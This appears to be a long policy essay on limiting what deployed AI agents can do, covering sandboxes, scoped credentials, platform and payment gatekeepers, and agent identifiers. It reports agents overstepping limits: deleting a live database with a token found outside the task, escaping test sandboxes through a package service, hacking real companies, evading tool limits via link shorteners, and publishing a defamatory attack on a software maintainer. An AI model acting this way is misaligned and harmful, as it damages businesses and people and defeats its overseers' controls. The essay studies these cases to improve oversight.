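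An isolated computer, or sandbox, contains only the files and connections that the deployer puts there. The agent can run any command inside it, but the sandbox blocks connections to anything outside. An agent in a sealed sandbox can therefore write a payment reminder but not send it. Most deployers need to make openings in the sandbox, and each opening needs its own rule.

### An agent that pays suppliers

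Suppose the roofing company sets up a second agent to answer emails from its 40 suppliers and pay their invoices. The quickest way is to give it the office manager's email password and her login for the company's bank account. It could then do almost anything she could. A more careful setup might look like this:

1. The agent has its own mailbox, which receives only suppliers' messages. It can send at most 20 emails an hour, and only to addresses on the supplier list.
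2. It can read purchase orders and delivery notes but can't change them. It can't open staff files or customer records.
3. It can pay only the bank accounts that the manager has already entered for those suppliers, up to £1,000 per payment and £3,000 per day. Anything larger waits for her.
4. It runs on a separate computer that holds no other passwords and can connect only to the mail server, the accounting system, the bank and the model's provider.

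The mail server, accounting system, bank and network have to enforce these limits, and the agent must not be able to edit them. An instruction to the agent such as "never pay more than £1,000" is much weaker, because it works only if the agent obeys.

| What might go wrong | What the limits do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster poses as a supplier and sends new bank details | The bank refuses to pay an account that isn't on the list | The manager may be fooled and add the account herself |
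| The agent keeps paying the same £900 invoice | The bank stops it after three payments in a day | The company has to ask the supplier for its money back |
| Instructions hidden in an email tell the agent to send out the customer list | The agent has no access to the list | It can still reveal one supplier's prices to another |
| The agent orders 400 pallets of slate instead of 40 | Nothing, because it sends the order by email to an approved supplier | The supplier may hold the company to the order |
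| The agent tells one supplier that another sells stolen slate | Nothing, because the recipient is approved | The accused supplier may lose business and sue |

The limits work well on money, because the agent can't pay out more than the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before anyone checks. If the limit resets at midnight, part of a day counts as a full day. When the manager is away from Friday evening to Monday morning, the agent can therefore use four daily allowances of £3,000 and pay out £12,000. A weekly limit of £5,000 would lower that figure, but it would delay real invoices in a busy week.

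Limits on credentials, tools and network access do much less to control what the agent writes. As in the Davos case, an agent can make an expensive promise without moving any money.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Cursor's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a practice copy of its live systems, when it found a credential that didn't match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company's cloud host.

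To do that, it needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. Railway's system carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the live database.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, because Railway stored the later ones with the volume. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

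Crane wrote this account before knowing that the data would be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway had recovered it. The loss was temporary, but it had already disrupted the rental businesses over the weekend.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and the agent's own system rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advisory, and that enforcement belongs in the token system and in the software that carries out deletions. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, similarly argues that the agent broke its rules but never exceeded the access it had been handed. "Handed" is a little misleading, since nobody gave the agent this token for its task. The token was in a file on the machine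 that the agent could read. A deployer that carefully chooses which credentials to give an agent can still lose control of it if the agent can read other credentials.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so each one could do everything. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says this token covered the whole account, but that Railway also had tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

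A token limited to the staging environment would have saved the database. But Crane wanted a token for managing domains, and the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where an agent can act but not which operations it can perform. If the domains belonged to live services, a token for the live environment might still have been able to delete the live volume. Railway also offers finer permissions, but designed them for outside apps acting on a user's behalf. So Crane seems to be wrong that no narrower token existed, but may be right that none suited the job.

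PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by running the agent on a computer without the token. Railway could have prevented the loss by making the deletion reversible, as it already did for deletions through its website. Railway (2026) has since extended this to deletions requested by programs, so a deleted volume now stays recoverable for 48 hours. That would have been ample time, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

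The delay is a small inconvenience. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a thread on Railway's support site, a customer wanted to delete a volume but kept finding it still there. Railway replied automatically that the volume had to remain for 48 hours and that "this window cannot be shortened". Most customers would probably accept that wait in exchange for protection from a mistake that takes nine seconds.

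### OpenAI's breached sandbox

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be in sandboxes with no internet access. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the cybersecurity test, and it had left one opening in the sandboxes. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that the agents could install software packages through a service the company ran internally. Unlike the agents, that service could reach the internet to fetch packages.

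OpenAI had therefore created a chokepoint, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and used the service to reach the rest of the internet. Their shared message board also ran on it, although OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to OpenAI's earlier statement, the agents also entered four accounts on other services with credentials that people had left exposed in public. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

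Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Broke Out of a Sandbox* reports that the company rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

One OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how much this mattered. They closed one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package service. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, the same day the rebuild was completed. The rebuild had removed the flaws OpenAI knew about, but the agents found others.

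OpenAI says its new network controls should ensure that breaking into one service isn't enough to reach the internet. It also now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in tests that involve tools. These measures have slowed its research. OpenAI's first statement accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity", and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold.

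### Anthropic's missing boundary

Anthropic also assumed that its models had no internet access during cybersecurity tests and told them so in its prompts, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* because the models had not "escaped", as there was no barrier to break.

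In each test, a model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In one, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company, so it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

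The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI was available for about an hour. One of the fifteen systems that ran it belonged to a security company that installs packages to scan them. The model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems. In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had noticed anything.

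In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. It still believed that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

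This is a good argument for limiting access. A closed connection would have stopped the model whether it sincerely believed it was in a simulation or was being reckless, and Anthropic wouldn't have needed to know which.

Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence. It now asks its testing partners to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access, and to keep access keys outside it. Before the evaluation, the model also has to try to break out of the sandbox under close human supervision, and report if it succeeds. Prompts should give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim about the environment that might be false.

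The two companies' failures differ in how easily a deployer could have found the problem. Testing whether a supposedly sealed computer can reach the internet is fairly easy, so a deployer has little excuse for not knowing. An unknown flaw in another company's software is much harder to find, and a deployer might miss it despite taking every ordinary precaution. Anthropic's case also shows that a deployer may not fully control its own chokepoint. Irregular had built the environment, and Anthropic wrongly assumed that the two companies had the same understanding of it.

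The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5, which was its standard practice for cybersecurity tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

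### Workarounds outside the hacking tests

In all of these tests, the models had instructions to break into systems and usually ran without the safeguards that customers get. A roofing company's agent has no such instructions, and Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

However, Anthropic described milder workarounds in its October report on its own evaluations and internal use. Claude had sent sensitive forms, such as the Philadelphia police tip, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It had also bypassed token or fee requirements for data and used link shorteners to avoid limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld most of the details and considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins.

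The web page tool is the most useful example for a deployer because it shows the model getting around a limit on its own tools. A rule that checks only the address an agent submits doesn't fully control which page the agent reaches. The roofing company would make the same mistake with its supplier list if its mail server checked only the "To" line, because the agent could still send a copy to anyone.

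A list of allowed sites also wouldn't necessarily protect data that a site charges for. The list will include any site the agent has a good reason to visit, and that site's free and paid pages may share the same address. If they do, the deployer's network would let the agent reach both.

### One gate, thousands of acts

Limits on access are most precise when each permission allows only a few kinds of action. Access to a browser, a command line or an email account allows thousands. An agent with permission to email a supplier can ask about deliveries, but it can also make promises, insult the supplier or lie. Railway's software would not have detected anything unusual in the PocketOS request. Abdelwahab explains that Railway honoured it just as it would have honoured a request from a customer's automated scripts, which had relied on the same system for years.

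A deployer can replace a broad tool with several narrow ones. Instead of letting the supplier agent write freely, the roofing company could give it a tool that sends only one message: "We have received invoice [number] and will pay it by [date]." The accounting system would fill in both blanks. The agent would then be very unlikely to defame anyone, although it might acknowledge the wrong invoice. It also couldn't answer a supplier who asked what to do about a broken pallet. The result would be close to the automatic replies that businesses used before language models, so the agent might not be worth paying for.

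Railway now offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and a set of predefined tools. Abdelwahab writes that because of those tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." That seems too strong. Predefined tools block operations outside the set, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity firm, says in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that safety increasingly depends on what authority agents have and which actions need approval. He is probably right, but that authority is hard to specify precisely. A company may want its agent to deal sensibly with suppliers, for example, but no credential can permit only sensible dealings.

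### Capping the worst loss

Supporters of access limits can reply that a deployer doesn't need to predict all those acts if it keeps the worst possible loss to one it can bear. The supplier agent can't pay out more than £12,000 over a weekend, whether it misreads an invoice, follows instructions hidden in an email or does something nobody has thought of. The PocketOS case supports this. Railway kept extra backups at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and PocketOS got its data back after a different kind of accident.

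Several layers should also be better than one. Suppose a narrow token and a network rule each fail to stop one harmful action in 20. If the failures are independent, only one harmful action in 400 gets past both (1/20 × 1/20).

But the failures may not be independent. Suppose that in one case in 50, the agent finds an administrator's password that lets it change both rules. Then both layers fail together in at least one case in 50, however good each looks on its own. The incidents of 2026 often involved a shared weakness of this kind. PocketOS's token worked across its whole account, so keeping practice work in a separate environment gave no protection, and the deletion erased the ordinary backups along with the database. At OpenAI, the package service was the sandbox's only opening, and agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other also used it to communicate. A deployer assessing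 its protection should therefore look for a password, machine or supplier that several of its limits depend on.

The cap also works only for things a deployer can count or restore. Money is the easiest to cap, and data is nearly as easy if there is a separate copy. A limit of 20 emails an hour restricts how many suppliers can receive a false statement, but not how much harm each email does. A single email telling the industry's largest buyer of slate that a small quarry sells stolen goods could ruin the quarry.

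## Controls held by platforms, payment networks and model providers

An action that the deployer's limits don't block still depends on other companies' systems. The roofing company's overnight email needed a model provider to generate the text and a mail service to deliver it. An online purchase also needs a seller's website and a payment network. Any of these companies could refuse, which makes them gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense.

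His third condition, reliable prevention, is the hardest for them to meet, because refusing a wrongdoer achieves little if a competitor will provide the same service.

### Four gates and the ways round them

| Gate | What it can see | Can it tell an agent from a person? | What it can refuse | Where a refused deployer can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The requests it serves, usually with the instructions and recent steps | Usually, because each request lists the agent's tools | One reply or the whole account | Another provider, or a model on the deployer's own computer |
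| Email or hosting service | Messages or posts, and how often the account sends them | Sometimes, from volume and timing | A message, a page or the account | Another service, or the deployer's own server |
| Receiving website | What happens on its own pages | Poorly, unless the agent identifies itself | A visit, an order or a customer's account | Another shop, if the aim is just to buy something |
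| Payment network | The amount, the seller and the card | Only if the agent's software reports it | The payment | Another card, a bank transfer or cryptocurrency |

The model provider often sees the most of what an agent does, but it can't see what the agent does through a rival's model, and rivals make its refusals less effective. Suppose ten companies offer suitable models, and each refuses a certain harmful request nine times in ten. If their failures are independent and a program tries all ten, at least one will comply about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Each extra provider makes a leak more likely because the request has to get past only one, unlike an extra layer in a deployer's own controls, which makes a leak less likely because an action has to pass every layer.

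That calculation assumes somebody is trying to get round the refusal, and the roofing company isn't. If its mail service had held back the email, nobody there would have opened an account elsewhere to send a false accusation. The agent might have tried another route, as agents sometimes do when a tool fails. Still, outside controls may work fairly well against a careless deployer even if they are useless against a determined one.

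Sometimes the receiving website is the only place to submit something. A given visa form has one State Department page, and a false tip on the Philadelphia police's website has to go through the police's own form. Such a site meets the third condition better than any other outside gate. But it usually does worst on the fourth, detection at reasonable cost, because it receives only a few lines of text in a form and none of the instructions that produced them.

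### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 tested most of these controls at once. The dispute was over matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, is one of the volunteers who decide which changes to its code to accept. He described the incident in four blog posts, beginning with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

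An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib on GitHub, where its developers share and discuss code. According to Simon Willison's blog (2026), the change offered a minor speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take responsibility for every contribution, and Shambaugh had written this task to give beginners something to learn on. The volunteers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from a person either.

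The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", attacking Shambaugh by name. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. It wrote that he was insecure, felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom", and it presented invented details as fact.

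The headline was right that Shambaugh was a gatekeeper. He refused to cooperate, and the code stayed out of matplotlib. But his refusal did not affect what the agent could publish elsewhere, and the post did some damage. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

At first, nobody said they had deployed the agent. The Shamblog published a record showing that the agent was active on GitHub for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in. An apology followed before the 59 hours ended, but the original post stayed up.

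Six days after the attack, the deployer came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". According to the deployer's account, quoted on The Shamblog, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about it. The deployer had told it to manage its own reminders, and typically sent it messages of five to ten words. When it reported a comment from another developer, the deployer usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After hearing that the post had been badly received, the deployer told the agent, "you should act more professional", and left it running.

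The agent also had a file of standing instructions named SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and "Don't stand down." Under "The Only Real Rule", it instructed the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The agent could edit the file, and the deployer didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh found nothing in it that resembled the elaborate tricks people use to get models past their safety training.

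The deployer's account may be false, since it is anonymous and nobody has the agent's full logs. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the deployer's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the deployer ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. Part of the evidence that the agent acted on its own is how quickly long posts appeared, day and night. But a deployer who wanted to escape blame would give the same account.

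### What the model providers and GitHub could see

The deployer had switched between several models from different companies so that no one company saw everything the agent did. One provider might have handled the requests in which the agent proposed its code, another those in which it researched Shambaugh, and a third those in which it wrote the apology. Each provider would have seen only some of the requests, and these would have looked like a programmer's ordinary work.

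If a company was serving the model that wrote the attack, it probably received the text of SOUL.md, the rejection and the agent's notes on Shambaugh, because a model can't write from material it hasn't received. That provider could therefore have refused this one request, and Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post for someone who asked on their websites. But a refusal might not have prevented the attack, because the deployer already had accounts with other providers, and OpenClaw can also use models that run on a personal computer.

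GitHub saw more of the agent's conduct than any one model provider necessarily did. The agent proposed its code there, argued with Shambaugh there and used GitHub's free web hosting for its blog. GitHub could have removed the post or suspended the account within minutes of a complaint. To act before a complaint, it would have needed a way to distinguish this post from the many angry posts that programmers write about each other. If the agent had lost its GitHub account, it could have moved the blog to another host in an afternoon, but it would have lost access to matplotlib's discussions, where it found readers.

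American law gives GitHub little reason to review what its users post. Section 230, with which Congress overrode the *Prodigy* decision, generally protects a host from liability for that content. Software wrote the text, but to GitHub it was still someone else's content.

### A deployer nobody can find

Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is in theory responsible for it, but in practice he had nobody to sue. Srinivasan (2026) points out that employer-style liability requires a court to identify a principal who authorised the agent's actions. Srinivasan is writing about chains of agents built by different companies, where there may be too many candidates. In Shambaugh's case there was presumably only one, whose name was unknown.

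Shambaugh might have found out who was behind the account. In the United States, a plaintiff can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order online services to disclose what they know. GitHub would have had an email address and some network addresses for the account, and any provider that charged for its model would have had payment details. Shambaugh's word "untraceable" is therefore a little strong, but such a lawsuit costs money and takes months, and the addresses may not identify anyone. He would also have had to show that the post made false statements of fact, since American law mostly protects opinions, and much of the post was opinion about his character.

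Anonymity also weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose an agent might do £50,000 of damage, and there is a 2% chance that the victim ever identifies the deployer. The deployer's expected liability is 0.02 × £50,000, or £1,000. If proper supervision would cost £3,000 of the deployer's time, the threat of a lawsuit won't be enough to motivate it. A stricter rule on what counts as careless doesn't help, because the 2% stays the same. Damages fifty times as large would restore the incentive in theory, but few individuals could pay them.

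The case for making these outside gatekeepers responsible is therefore mixed under Kraakman's theory. Practicable penalties cannot deter an anonymous deployer, so the first condition favours making somebody else responsible. But the third condition fails because the same deployer had several model providers and could probably have found several hosts.

### One purchase, from instruction to dispute

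Payment companies know more about who is behind an agent's action. A person has to open an account before an agent can spend from it, and banks have to check who their customers are. But they usually have no record of what the customer told the agent to buy.

Google published the first version of its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to supply that record. It relies on digital signatures, which let anyone check that a particular person or company approved a document and that nobody has changed it since. Suppose the roofing company's manager wants nails for a job that starts on Monday and tells an agent to buy them overnight. Under that version of AP2, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

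1. The manager's software turns her request into a list of limits: roofing nails, up to 20 boxes, no more than £30 a box, before Friday. She signs it on her phone. AP2 calls this an intent mandate.
2. The agent finds a seller. The seller sends back a basket with the exact goods, price and delivery terms, and signs it, so it can't later change the price.
3. The software checks that the basket falls within her limits and attaches the two documents to the order.
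4. It sends the card network and her bank a shorter record, which shows that an agent is involved and that she was not present. The bank approves or declines the payment.
5. The money reaches the seller through the card network in the usual way, typically a few days later.

If the buyer is unhappy with the order, she complains to her bank, and both the bank and the seller can consult the signed documents. If the basket was for 20 boxes at £28 each and only 12 arrive, the seller has little basis for contesting the complaint because it signed for 20. If the basket was for £35 a box, the agent went beyond what she signed, and the loss should fall on whoever supplied or accepted the faulty order. AP2 provides the evidence, but contracts and the card network's rules determine who pays.

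Now suppose the agent orders 20 boxes of steel nails at £28 each for a job that needs copper ones, and the seller delivers them as ordered. The buyer's signature proves that she gave the agent authority to buy within set limits, but not that it used that authority sensibly. Because the purchase is within every limit she signed, her bank will probably treat the £560 as spending she authorised, and she will have to ask the seller to take the nails back.

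Mistaken purchases also raise Kolt's "many hands" problem. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of an agent mistakenly buying from an airline, an error that the deployer, the user and the airline could each have prevented. AP2 prevents some disputes over blame because the parties no longer have to rely on anyone's memory of the instruction.

Other payment schemes solve different parts of the problem. OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month as AP2. It gives the seller a payment token that only that seller can use, up to a set amount and for a limited time, so a leaked token is of little use to a thief. The seller can still decline the order. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025,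 approved agents sign their visits to a shop's website so the shop can distinguish them from other automated traffic.

These controls are useful for deployers who want to be accountable, but others can avoid them by typing a card number into an ordinary checkout page. The network then processes the transaction as an ordinary purchase. The schemes also begin at checkout, so they would not have recorded the Davos sponsorship, which the agent agreed to in a message.

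### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop might prefer to keep some agents out altogether. Amazon has been trying to block the agent in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The agent, called the Assistant, can shop in a customer's Amazon account.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise such agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to send a distinctive "user-agent string", the text that software uses to identify itself to a website. Amazon could have used that string to recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon still put up a technical barrier in August 2025. According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released a version that got round the barrier within 24 hours.

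In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and a similar California statute. It had a helpful precedent in a 2016 case involving Facebook and Power Ventures. According to Mondaq, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could withdraw a third party's access even if users had given that third party their passwords.

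A district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. The Ninth Circuit paused it about a week later, before it took effect, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August the court set the injunction aside.

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the customer had entered Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The customer's computer then carries out those instructions on Amazon's site. Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

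The court also called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", which is close to Ferguson's view. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried about criminalising ordinary customers who use agents. The court applied the rule of lenity, under which unclear criminal statutes are read in the defendant's favour.

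Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (quoted in MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon's argument is nearly the same as Kraakman's for choosing a gatekeeper, although Amazon was asking for a right to refuse and not a duty. If courts accept it, a customer whose account a rogue agent has emptied may use the argument against Amazon.

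The case then continued in the lower court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling was based on an early record of how the Assistant works, so it could carry much less weight if that record is wrong. The ruling also did not settle what would happen with an agent that has more autonomy or that contacts a site directly from its maker's servers.

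As far as this case goes, a website may still refuse a user's agent. Nothing in the ruling stops Amazon from blocking agents by technical means, and a footnote preserves its power to regulate access through its terms of service for users. But Amazon cannot, at least for now, use the hacking law against the maker of an agent that gets through. It can still enforce its terms against its own customers, but that would mean punishing people who were only trying to buy something. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, warns that if every site can set such terms, people may unknowingly break contracts when they send an agent to do their errands.

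Amazon has also gone back to technical barriers. It began blocking Muse, Meta's consumer agent, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse uses passwords and payment details without being able to see them. The block shows that a site can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself, but Amazon's experience with Comet suggests that the site may be able to do so only until the agent's next update.

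### The disabled Facebook pages

Websites that refuse agents sometimes refuse the wrong ones. Joe Thomas owns Kong Koatings, an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina, and finds his customers through Facebook advertisements. He had used a Muse AI agent for several months to run parts of the business, including making and posting videos. In November 2026, after he gave the agent access to his Facebook pages, Meta's moderation system disabled them. Koebler reports in *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (2026) that the system had flagged the agent as a suspected hacker.

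Meta had made the agent and ran the site that blocked it, so it was the company best placed to tell a customer's agent from an intruder. Yet the pages stayed down for about a week, and new enquiries stopped.

Thomas says the agent handled the whole response. It wrote to journalists, complained to several government agencies, faxed the White House and arranged a call with the office of Senator Tim Scott. After Scott's office got involved, a person from Meta contacted Thomas, and he soon had his pages back. On 16 November he sued Meta in a county court for $75,000, claiming to have lost at least $25,000 of work. He told Koebler that the agent had filed the suit itself.

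Thomas's chances against Meta look poor. *Another Facebook Account Termination, Another Failed Lawsuit*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a similar claim, *Karam v. Meta*, by a man who couldn't advertise his business after Meta restricted his account. The court dismissed it on three grounds, including Section 230, which covers content provided by someone other than the service, as the content in Karam's case was. Thomas might reply that Meta's own agent made his videos, but Meta could answer that Thomas told the agent to make them, or that it shut the pages over a security concern unrelated to the videos.

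These cases suggest that an American platform faces little legal risk whether it blocks too little or too much. Section 230 protects it when it leaves up a user's false post, and often when it closes an honest user's account. How strict it is therefore depends on its commercial interests. Meta loses some advertising revenue when it wrongly shuts a small business's page, but Thomas's claimed loss of $25,000 in a week was probably far larger than Meta's. Meta had hardly any liability to fear when it obstructed an honest business, unlike Kraakman's nervous gatekeepers.

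### Agent identifiers

Many of these problems come from missing information. Amazon couldn't recognise Comet, Meta's moderation system apparently didn't recognise Muse, and Shambaugh couldn't find MJ Rathbun's deployer. An agent identifier, a label attached to an agent's requests or posts, would supply some of that information.

Different parties need the label to disclose different information. Amazon wants to know that a visitor is an agent and which company makes it. A user-agent string can state both, but any program can send a false one, so Visa's protocol uses signatures. Shambaugh needed the name of the person responsible. He has called for rules on "operator liability and ownership traceability" that platforms would have a duty to enforce.

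Privacy is the most obvious objection to naming an agent's owner. If the agent carried the same label everywhere, the sites it visited could combine their records and learn that one person had asked about a medical condition, a divorce lawyer and a new job. People also have good reasons to publish anonymously, for example about an employer, and those reasons still apply when they use an agent to do it.

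A common reply to the concern about tracking is that an agent's label need not reveal its owner's name. A registry could give the agent a different number for each site and disclose the owner's identity only under a court order. Shambaugh could then have used the agent's number to get its owner's name through a court. This would address much of the concern, but people would have to trust the registry, whose list of owners would be very attractive to hackers and governments. The registry would also be another gatekeeper, able to refuse someone an agent altogether.

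The competition objection is that sites could use the labels to block rivals' agents. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes Amazon's dispute with Meta as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, and one of its complaints is that outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which sounds more like a commercial worry than a security one. A reliable label would let it easily turn away every competitor's agent. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon already plans to block Google's and OpenAI's. The Ninth Circuit judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice".

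Amazon replies that delivery apps work openly with restaurants, and that a business should be free to decide whether to take part. That seems reasonable for a small restaurant, but less so for a marketplace that many sellers can't avoid. A legislature could require agents to identify themselves while forbidding large platforms to refuse them without a security reason. Platforms would then cite security for most refusals, and someone would have to check those claims. But without labels, customers' agents may continue to be mistaken for intruders, as Thomas's was when a signed label from Muse might have kept his pages open.

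Evasion is a harder problem. Deployers who meant to cause trouble could leave the identifier off their agents, especially if they ran free software on their own computers. Police can spot and stop a car without number plates, but an agent without an identifier looks like a person. To exclude such agents, a site would have to ask its human visitors to prove that they are human, so much of the burden would fall on people who have no agent.

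Identifiers would probably help more with deployers like MJ Rathbun's, who seems to have been more careless and curious than malicious. Matplotlib's volunteers already knew they were dealing with an AI agent, so labeling it as one would have added nothing, and the post would still have appeared eight hours into the run. But if GitHub had required a registered owner for every automated account, someone could have reached the deployer on the first day. The deployer might also have read the blog more carefully if their name had been attached to it.

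## Longer tasks and several agents at once

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh ran for 59 hours, and its deployer's messages to it were typically five to ten words long. In long tasks like this, an agent takes more actions for each human decision, harm can build up from steps that each look acceptable, and the agent has time to try again after a refusal. When agents deal with other companies' agents, it is also hard to tell whose agent caused what.

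### One instruction, hundreds of actions

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose each action an agent takes has a 0.1% chance of causing a harm that gets past the deployer's controls, and the outcome of one action doesn't affect the next. Each action then has a 99.9% chance of causing no such harm, so the chance of at least one harm in n actions is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each action carries an independent 0.1% risk of error, the risk of at least one error is about 5% over 50 actions and about 39% over 500. To keep the risk of a 500-action task at 5%, the deployer would have to cut the risk per action to about 0.01%.

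Some tasks are much longer. According to Anthropic's September assessment of its models' break-ins, each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package reached 1,881 actions. If each action had a 0.1% chance of causing harm, a task of that length would have an 85% chance of causing harm at least once. A person who spent 16 seconds on each action would need more than eight hours to approve them all.

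The formula assumes that errors are independent, but often they won't be. An agent that has confused two men with the same surname will probably confuse them again in its next email. Suppose one task in 50 starts with such a misunderstanding, and 5% of the actions in that task cause harm, while all other tasks cause none. The average rate of harm is still 0.1% per action. But the chance that a 500-action task causes any harm falls from 39% to 2%, and a task that goes wrong causes about 25 harms instead of one or two.

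An emergency stop is therefore much more useful when errors are correlated. If errors are independent, stopping an agent after its first harm usually prevents no others. If they are correlated, the first harm comes after about 20 actions on average, and stopping the agent then prevents nearly all the later harms, provided somebody notices the first.

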